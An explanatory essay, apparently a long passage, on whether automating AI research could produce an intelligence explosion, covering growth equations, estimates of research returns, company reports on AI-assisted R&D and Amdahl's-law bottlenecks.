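Fermi's pile had a multiplication factor of 1.0006, meaning that each neutron led to 1.0006 new neutrons. In his November 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky compares this with a factor of 0.9994, which the pile might have had with one fewer uranium brick.

The difference is small at first. If a reaction starts with 100 neutrons, after a hundred generations there are about 94 at the lower factor and 106 at the higher one. After 10,000 generations, the reaction at the lower factor has almost certainly died out, while the other has about 40,000 neutrons. Fermi didn't have to assume this growth, because he could calculate when it would begin.

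The speed of growth depends on how long each generation lasts as well as on the multiplication factor. At a factor of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. That took two minutes in Fermi's pile, but it would have taken more than a thousand years if each generation had lasted a year.

Yudkowsky calls the analogy between Fermi's pile and AI "inexact". Uranium atoms split in the same way every time, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and discoveries have no common unit. He suggests describing a self-improving AI coarsely enough to ask what its average multiplication factor is. One commenter on the post objected that Fermi had a precise model, so the story hardly supports a warning against trusting models. Another replied that Yudkowsky was arguing for a change in the pace of progress like the one in the pile, but had not yet produced the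 mathematics to quantify it.

The factor can also change once the reaction is under way. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines an unknown effect that raised it from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the reaction grew, too quickly for anyone to shut the pile down. Nuclear physicists met a similar surprise in the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when lithium-7 that the hydrogen bomb's designers had treated as inert turned out to react. Someone who measures the feedback in AI research while it is weak may likewise miss an effect that appears only as it grows.

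### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identified the assumption that Good's argument needs. This assumption, the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build an AI that is 10% more intelligent than they are. If the thesis holds, that AI can design another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 49 such steps the latest AI is over a hundred times as intelligent as people.

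Chalmers also describes how this might fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Intelligence might also have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

The proportionality thesis isn't circular, because it contains no claim about time. For the same reason, it isn't enough to forecast speed, so the 49 steps could take 49 days or 49 decades. Chalmers argues that superintelligence would come "soon after" AI surpasses people, meaning within decades. He bases this on a separate premise, that such AIs would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

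Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper gives the growth of hardware as a reason to doubt it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers have not become 33 million times as intelligent. That is a good reason to doubt that more hardware brings proportionately more intelligence. It doesn't test the thesis directly, because people designed all those circuits, and the thesis is about what happens when the designers become more intelligent.

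In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his paper of the same name, Chalmers calls the thesis the key issue and says he is mildly disappointed that no commentator focused on it. He also repeats a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher trains even better teachers, who train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Few people expect one, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. AI design may differ from teaching in this respect, but someone has to show that it does.

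### Fizzling out or taking off

Sammy Martin, who writes about takeoff on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes AI systems that make a few improvements and then stop from systems that keep finding more. If a small gain in ability separates the two, progress speeds up abruptly, as the chain reaction did in the nuclear pile. But self-improvement may also begin gradually, with AI that speeds up research slightly arriving before AI that speeds it up a lot.

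In *Modelling Continuous Progress*, which he posted in June 2020, Martin adapts Bostrom's equation to cover both cases. Let I be the AI's intelligence, c the constant effort of people, f the fraction of its intelligence that the AI can use to improve itself, and s the strength of that contribution. The model then amounts to

dI/dt = I × (c + s × f × I)

As the AI approaches and passes the level needed for self-improvement, f rises from 0 to 1, either gradually or all at once. Suppose c and s are both 1, and the level needed is I = 3. If f rises all at once, I grows at a rate of 1 until it reaches 3, and the rate then jumps to 4. If f rises gradually, growth starts to accelerate earlier. In one example, the rate is already 1.1 at I = 1, and it rises to 2.5 at I = 3 and 5.4 at I = 5.

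Martin also converted one set of results into economic terms by assuming that the doubling time without self-improvement matches the world economy's, about 23 years, an assumption he calls "irresponsible". With a gradual switch to self-improvement, the next doublings took 9 years, 4 years and about 1 year. With an abrupt switch, there were two doublings of 23 years and then one of about a year. Only the gradual version counts as a slow takeoff on Christiano's test, although both end in explosive growth. The speed of that growth depends mostly on s. When Martin lowered s to 0.1, the takeoff became much slower even if self-improvement began fairly abruptly.

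The explosion in this model comes from Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Once f reaches 1, the AI's contribution is proportional to I², where one factor of I is the AI's own effort and the other comes from this assumption. Martin follows Bostrom in inferring it from exponential progress in computing, which both take to have happened under roughly constant effort. But effort has grown, since the industry has hired far more researchers and spent far more money, so the same progress is compatible with rising recalcitrance. Fodor could object that Martin's model still assumes falling recalcitrance, the part that most needs evidence.

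### The growth equation

A better model has to separate the effort that goes into research from the difficulty of making progress. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed such a model for technology in general, known as semi-endogenous growth theory. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.5 times as much progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes about 41% longer than the one before. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to the growing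 number of researchers.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord explains how recent work adapts this equation to AI. Suppose AI can do AI research as well as people. Let A be the efficiency of its software, so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. The supply of research labour is then computing power, C, times efficiency:

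L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, which we can call k. (It has nothing to do with the neutron factor that physicists call k.) The equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is exponential when p is 1 and faster than exponential when p is above 1. That happens exactly when λ is greater than β. Since β is positive, we can divide both by it, so the condition is the same as

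r = λ / β > 1

When the supply of researchers doubles, the ratio r is roughly the number of times efficiency can double before progress falls back to its earlier rate. In the AI loop, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the supply of researchers. If r is above 1, those extra researchers more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next doubling, so growth speeds up.

The ratio r and the exponent p are easy to confuse, because Ord writes r for the exponent, while others use r for the ratio. Both equal 1 at the threshold, but they usually differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. If λ is 0.12 and β is 0.1, r is still 1.2, but p is only 1.02, and growth accelerates much more slowly.

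This derivation answers the charge of circularity because it does not assume that progress will be rapid. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 again, L is constant while a fixed number of people do the research, and the exponent on A is 1 − β, or 0.5, so progress slows in percentage terms. Once AI does the research, the same two values give an exponent of 1.1, and progress accelerates. An economist could estimate both values from a period when growth was slowing and derive the later acceleration from them.

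The derivation does assume that AI labour can replace human labour in every part of research, and that research can continue without more computing power. Whether the need for experiments and computing power slows the process is a separate dispute.

### What changes when p passes 1

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. The solutions are

A = (1 + 0.1t)^10 for p = 0.9

A = e^t for p = 1

A = 1 / (1 − 0.1t)^10 for p = 1.1

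where t is the time in years.

| Years | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. The first doubling takes between 8.0 and 8.6 months in all three cases, and after a year the results would be hard to tell apart with any realistic measurement. With p at 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so it takes ten doublings for the doubling time to halve. The gap between the cases becomes enormous only because this continues for years.

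A loop that stays below the threshold can still grow quickly. With p at 0.9 in the table, returns diminish and A never becomes infinite, yet it rises 58-fold in five years and reaches 1,024 in ten. The table therefore doesn't support the sharp division Yudkowsky drew in 2008, when he argued that a self-improving AI would either peter out quickly or explode, because anything in between would require a law of diminishing returns that was exactly right.

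The model also leaves the initial speed, k, as an input. If k is 0.01 instead of 1, everything takes a hundred times as long, so with p at 1.1, A takes a century to nearly triple and a thousand years to become infinite. If k is 100, a loop with p at only 0.9 reaches 1,024 in about five weeks. A loop with diminishing returns and a fast start can easily outrun one with increasing returns and a slow start. To estimate how long a takeoff would last, researchers therefore need to measure k as well as p.

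### The time each loop takes

Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite, and people who use these equations generally assume that the equations would stop fitting reality before then. Ord argues that the infinity also depends on an unrealistic assumption in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, which is that every improvement begins contributing to the next one immediately. In practice, someone has to write the new code, test it and perhaps train a new model first, so the generation time (one pass around the loop) is never zero.

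For example, if p = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after exactly one year in the continuous equation. If improvements instead take effect only once a year, so that A² is added to A each year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the following years. A still grows extremely fast, but it is finite on every date.

The same change has a large effect on the third column of the table. With p at 1.1 and yearly loops, A reaches 47 after five years instead of 1,024, and about 7,900 after ten years instead of infinity. The continuous equation is a good approximation only if many loops fit into the time A takes to double.

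For A to become infinite by a certain date, infinitely many loops have to fit in before it. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described how this could happen in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

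2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as independent of an intelligence explosion. If each generation in Solomonoff's example were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would exceed every finite level within the same four years. The gain in intelligence would follow from the proportionality thesis, and faster computers would shorten each generation.

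For A to become infinite, generation times have to shrink quickly enough. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the nth works n times as fast as the first. The first ten generations take just under 6 years and the first thousand take about 15, but the total keeps growing without limit, so A never becomes infinite. If the nth generation instead works n² times as fast, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an unlimited one, which can happen even if the gain per generation never increases.

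A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity, because only a finite number of loops can fit between two dates and each adds a finite amount, however large. Ord thinks such a minimum very likely. Some loops are short, such as an AI rewriting the software that manages its own prompts and tools, which may take seconds. But these loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI capable, and he expects their gains to run out soon if nothing else improves. Designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

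Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. After four years, speed is 64 times its starting level instead of infinite. After five years, it is about 260,000 times its starting level.

So ruling out a singularity doesn't rule out a very rapid takeoff. If the minimum generation time is one month, a tenfold gain takes a little over three months, which would be moderate in Bostrom's terms. If the minimum is one day, the same gain takes a little over three days. In Ord's picture of an intelligence explosion, growth begins at the pace of human research, accelerates while generation times are falling, continues exponentially at a much higher rate once they stop falling, and eventually levels off. He adds that even a constant tenfold speedup would bring many of the dangers,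 since a decade of progress would happen every year.

### What measurements can settle

Ord argues that even if we can measure λ and β, we can't tell from the measurements whether an explosion is coming, because whether A becomes infinite depends on how it grows at every later level.

For example, suppose researchers measure p at 0.9 while A rises from 1 to 100, which takes just under six years with k at 1. They conclude that A will never become infinite. But if progress then becomes easier and p rises to 1.1, with no jump in the speed of progress, A becomes infinite about 16 years later. They could just as easily make the opposite mistake, since measuring p at 1.1 up to A = 100 doesn't show that it will stay there.

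Growth rates can also keep rising without a measure ever becoming infinite. An AI measure that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on would grow faster than exponentially but stay finite on every date. Even the continuous equation allows such growth if p isn't constant. When dA/dt equals A × log A, for example, A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite. Ord suggests this could happen if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, but any tendency for ideas to get harder to find would easily prevent it.

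Small measurement errors also matter a great deal near the threshold. An estimate of p = 1 ± 0.1 covers all three columns of the table. That range gives values from 2.6 to 2.9 after one year, and from 613 to 10 billion after nine years.

Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as evidence against it. He recommends tracking whether the exponent is changing and how far generation times could fall, and suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. His objection weakens forecasts of a takeoff less than forecasts of a singularity, because a takeoff only has to cover the range from human level to far beyond it, so the value of p at some unreachable level doesn't matter. But the measurements come from before the takeoff, and the forecast requires p to hold during it.

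Doubling A gives developers twice as many AI researchers, or the same number working twice as fast, without making any of them better at problems they couldn't solve before. Ord therefore calls this a model of an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He thinks it may give something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But even unlimited computing power might not help AI with tasks for which nobody has a clear way to score the answers.

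Chalmers makes a related point by distinguishing an ability that feeds back on itself, as programming might, from the ability people care about. An explosion in the first brings an explosion in the second only if the two rise together, and he regards whether they do as a substantive question for each ability. A takeoff is a rise in ability, so any forecast of one based on software efficiency needs a premise connecting efficiency to ability.

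Some measures could become infinite without anything dramatic happening. METR's time horizon would do so if an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR uses, even if that AI were still worse than people at learning new skills. But changing the scale of a measure doesn't affect whether it becomes infinite. If a measure grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, but if the measure becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

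### How much speed the loop adds

The equation separates the speed the loop produces from the speed it starts with. The table below shows how long various efficiency gains take, as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes.

| Exponent | Tenfold gain | Millionfold gain | Unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 3.6 | 42 | never |
| p = 1 | 3.3 | 20 | never |
| p = 1.1 | 3.1 | 11 | 15 |
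| p = 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Over a tenfold range, the loop makes little difference. Raising p from 1 to 1.1 cuts the time by less than a tenth. Over a millionfold range, the same increase cuts the time almost in half, and raising p to 1.5 cuts it to about a sixth. So the importance of the loop depends on how far the takeoff has to go, and on whether p stays above 1 for the whole distance.

If the first doubling after AI takes over the research takes six months and p is 1.5, a millionfold gain in efficiency takes about 20 months. At a steady six months per doubling, it would take ten years. Most of that difference comes from the loop, and nobody had to assume that efficiency would ever double in a day. If a millionfold gain is enough to take AI far beyond human level, the loop produces a moderate takeoff from a fairly ordinary starting speed.

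A takeoff lasting a day is much harder to derive. In Jones's equation, λ is at most 1 and β is positive, so p is always below 2. Even as p approaches 2, a tenfold gain takes about 1.8 times as long as the first doubling. For the tenfold gain to happen within a day, the first doubling would have to take about 13 hours or less. The earlier version of Bostrom's argument, which had no feedback, required a doubling about every seven hours. The strongest loop the equation allows therefore gives the AI roughly twice as long for its first doubling, but the AI must still be improving extraordinarily fast when the takeoff begins.

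The loop can reach that pace if it runs long enough. If p is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the doubling time falls to about ten hours after roughly 3.4 years, by which time efficiency has risen about 700,000-fold. Since the equation applies only once AI can do research as well as people, those years would be part of the takeoff. Progress could become as fast as Bostrom imagined near the end, but the whole takeoff would last years unless k was already very large at the start.

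## How strong is the feedback loop in AI research so far?

Once AI does AI research, the work will speed up or slow down depending on the returns ratio r, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. People still do much of the research, so nobody can measure r in a fully automated loop yet. Economists instead estimate it from years when people did nearly all the research, and assume that AI researchers would face the same returns.

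### Estimates from past progress

An estimate of r needs only two growth rates. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth of efficiency is proportional to L^λ / A^β, where L is research effort and A is efficiency. If efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate, the top and bottom of that fraction must have grown equally fast. So

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

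If research effort doubled twice over some period while efficiency doubled three times, r was 1.5.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in a 2025 study for the research group Forethought, comparing how fast efficiency had doubled in several areas of AI with how fast research inputs had grown. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated r for computer vision, after Ege Erdil and colleagues had done so for computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added an estimate for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate and collects the earlier ones.

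| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none | 1–4 |

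Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because all the studies have trouble measuring research effort. For language models, Ho and Whitfill counted published papers on language processing, which misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature of language models that came largely from computer vision. They also suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research in companies. If so, a measure that covered both would show slower growth in effort and a higher r.

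Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing about 3.7-fold. Giving computing two-thirds of the weight, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while efficiency grew about threefold. That makes r about 0.96, half of what the same authors got from counting papers. (They add that r would effectively fall to a third if computing power stopped growing, which depends on how well extra researchers can make up for missing experiments.)

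Estimates of efficiency growth differ even more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list several. Some cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and others cover the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples every year, they imply very different values of r:

| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
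|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.1 |

The first two rows come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms had improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. Most estimates of r, however, assume that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. If it doesn't, some of the progress credited to research depended on growing computing power and would not continue without that growth.

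Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Any further rise in A adds nothing until T grows as well. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips could then invent excellent algorithms that nobody has the computing power to use.

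But Gundlach's finding has another possible explanation. Developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more computing power every year. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for different algorithms. We can't tell from the historical record how many they would find, since computing power grew throughout.

Tadepalli's estimate avoids part of this problem by focusing on the computing power needed to run a model, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its existing chips. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year. That figure comes from a small set of openly available models over a short period, so Tadepalli combined it with three estimates based on training, which lowered it to 2.5-fold. Dividing by the growth in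 staff, about 2.4-fold a year, gives an r of 1.07. At that value, doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to maintain the pace of progress.

Tadepalli adds the condition that AI must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, since cheaper AI researchers are of limited use if they can't do some of the work. Tadepalli estimates this speed from METR's time horizon, attributing 46% of its growth to better software. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting ratio is 3.45, above the required 1. However, this assumes that length is the only thing that makes a task hard for AI, so a short task requiring unusual judgment would count as easy.

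In 200,000 simulations with different input values, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is growing. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new models.

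### Diminishing returns and Moore's law

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion must provide much stronger evidence than this. They predict that very fast growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Because such growth is so unusual, he thinks we should give the prediction a low probability until someone offers excellent reasons for it. He cites a 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of world population and implied an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

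Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

He also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. From 1971 to 2014, research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up with Moore's law only by spending far more on research. Thorstad expects AI researchers to have the same difficulty, because easy discoveries become scarce no matter who is doing the research.

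Bloom's figures still imply that r was about 5, which is above 1. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014. If progress stayed steady while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort must have grown eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, and each new doubling in the count took only about 14% more effort than the one before.

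β can be above 0 and still be smaller than λ, so r can stay well above 1 even as each researcher achieves less and less. In the fishing analogy, a fleet can keep increasing its catch for a while if every catch pays for more than enough extra boats to offset the growing scarcity of fish. Jones's equation already includes the compounding that Thorstad emphasises, because it makes each doubling harder than the last.

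The reply works only if each gain adds researchers. More transistors didn't automatically produce more chip designers, so the industry had to hire them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that there was some feedback, because better chips ran better design software. The industry still needed eighteen times as much effort. In AI research, doubling the efficiency of a system that can do the whole job would double the research workforce on the same chips, but present systems can't do the whole job.

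Thorstad is more convincing when he says that returns measured over one period may not last. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by contrasting Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The estimates of r cover more than one case, but they too come from a fairly young field.

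Another of his arguments depends on the choice of scale. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But those ratings are logarithms of playing strength, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains. A player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Neither scale measures how much better the program would be at research.

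The high r for transistors also suggests that looking only at software may miss part of the feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes other kinds of research and lets economic growth pay for more of it. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of software progress by 0.8% and of hardware progress by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. Either field alone would slow down in percentage terms, because 0.8 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each progresses 1.1% faster, so together they accelerate.

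In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth became infinite within six years if AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation assumes this level of automation and doesn't predict when AI will be capable of it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar effect among companies. If they share improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no company's research would be on its own.

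### The loop at its present strength

An r above 1 wouldn't mean that progress is accelerating now, because r describes a loop in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present loop, with people still in it, is strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

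The return to research is again r, and they put it at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. For the last quantity, they estimate that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. When r is 1, research effort must double for the next doubling of efficiency to take as long as the previous one. Those 4.5 points therefore have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

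Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with experience, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. There was then no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. If that entire gain came from the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. To reach the threshold, the 16 points would have had to make engineers nearly twelve times as productive.

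Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", although the loops seem to be getting stronger. They consider the self-reported fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gains at only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. A gain in engineering also overstates the gain in research, which needs computing power as well as labour.

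The gap between 9% and 15% makes the conclusion look more secure than it is, because the return to research could be higher than 1. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The loop would then already be strong enough if the engineers' fourfold figure were right. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

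An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first ten points brought no gain and the last six brought all of it, the average would still be 9%, but each recent point would have added about 23%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to rise with capability, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

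Even if the loop crosses the threshold, the acceleration may not last or spread. Some software has little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. AI may also become very good at improving algorithms, where changes can be tested quickly, without improving as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

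### What AI companies report

AI companies have better data on their own research than outsiders do, but they choose what to publish. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic sorted its work on developing models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models for the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

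The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. This claim was also based on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

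Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, recent gains on general tests have not made the models much better at the work that matters for the loop. Flat scores don't rule out some speedup, since a company can also run more copies of a model or use it for more of its projects.

Other company figures point to rapid change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also reported that Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than people half the time, and that Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

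An eightfold increase in useful research is hard to reconcile with the overall pace of progress. If λ is 0.6, eight times the effort should make progress about 3.5 times as fast, other things being equal. Instead, the best score on the Epoch index has risen at a steady rate since 2024. Much of the extra code may add little, or the remaining problems may have become harder, and in either case the amount of code written is a poor measure of progress.

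The share of research that AI does isn't a measure of r either, since r determines whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose two companies have both automated all their research, with λ at 0.6 and the same fixed amount of computing power. At both, efficiency doubled every eight months before automation, and the first doubling afterwards takes two months. The only difference is that β is 0.75 at the first company, so r is 0.8, and 0.5 at the second, so r is 1.2.

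| | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI does | 100% | 100% |
| First doubling of efficiency | 2 months | 2 months |
| Second doubling | 2.2 months | 1.9 months |
| Thirteenth doubling | 7 months | 0.9 months |
| Time for all thirteen | 52 months | 18 months |

Both companies have automated the same share of their work and got the same initial speedup, but the first company's feedback loop is fizzling out while the second's is accelerating.

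The second row of doubling times is the first sign of the loop's direction, but the difference is only about ten days. Real companies also keep adding staff and chips, so observers would have to work out how much of any acceleration comes from those additions. Cunningham and colleagues say the most useful missing data are how fast efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide their research spending and how much AI contributes to technical advances. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds how well each improvement carries over into the next model and how long a development cycle takes. In its model, self-amplification doesn't start at any particular level of capability, so test scores alone can't show when it will begin.

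While people still do part of the work, repeated experiments could show whether a weak loop is about to strengthen. A company could randomly assign its newest model to some research teams and the previous model to similar teams, then compare how much progress they make with the same computing power. Suppose each new model scores one point higher on the Epoch index than the last. If the teams with the newer model are about 5% more productive each time, the loop is staying weak. If their advantage grows from 5% to 9% and then 13% over three releases, the loop is approaching the 15% threshold.

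## Do the slowest steps hold back the whole process?

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI becomes able to do half of the work 100 times as fast. The AI's share then takes half a day instead of 50 days, but people still need 50 days for theirs, so the project goes about twice as fast. An infinitely fast AI would save only another half day. The effect of automating research therefore depends heavily on the work that AI still can't do.

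The general rule is Amdahl's law, which goes back to the computer architect Gene Amdahl's work on splitting programs between processors. If AI does a share f of the work 100 times as fast as people do, then

speed of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/100)

| Share of the work AI does | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 99.9% | 91 |
| 100% | 100 |

Someone who doubts a fast takeoff can point to the top of this table, where superhuman speed at half the work merely doubles the pace. Someone who expects one can point to the bottom, where automating the last tenth of the work makes research eleven times as fast. (The limit is milder than under the minimum rule, because people can move from the automated work to the rest.)

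The next table shows research speed over five years, starting when AI does half the work. On the steady path, AI's share of the work rises by 10 percentage points each year. On the slowing path, AI each year takes on a fifth of the work people still do.

| Year | Steady path: share automated | Research speed | Slowing path: share automated | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
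| 1 | 60% | 2.5 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 70% | 3.3 | 68% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 80% | 4.8 | 74% | 3.8 |
| 4 | 90% | 9.2 | 80% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 100% | 100 | 84% | 5.8 |

On the steady path, research speed takes four years to rise from 2 to 9 and only one more to reach 100. No component has to improve suddenly for this to happen, since AI takes over the same amount of work every year. The slowing path has no such burst, and AI doesn't do 99% of the work until the eighteenth year.

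Suppose that getting from human level to far beyond it would take ten years of research at the human pace. At 9.2 times that pace it would take 13 months, and at 100 times it would take five weeks. Finishing in a single day would require research to go 3,650 times as fast, so people could do no more than 0.03% of the work, even if AI did its part instantly. A fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense therefore requires almost complete automation, while a moderate one could happen with people still doing a tenth of the research.

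### Uneven skills

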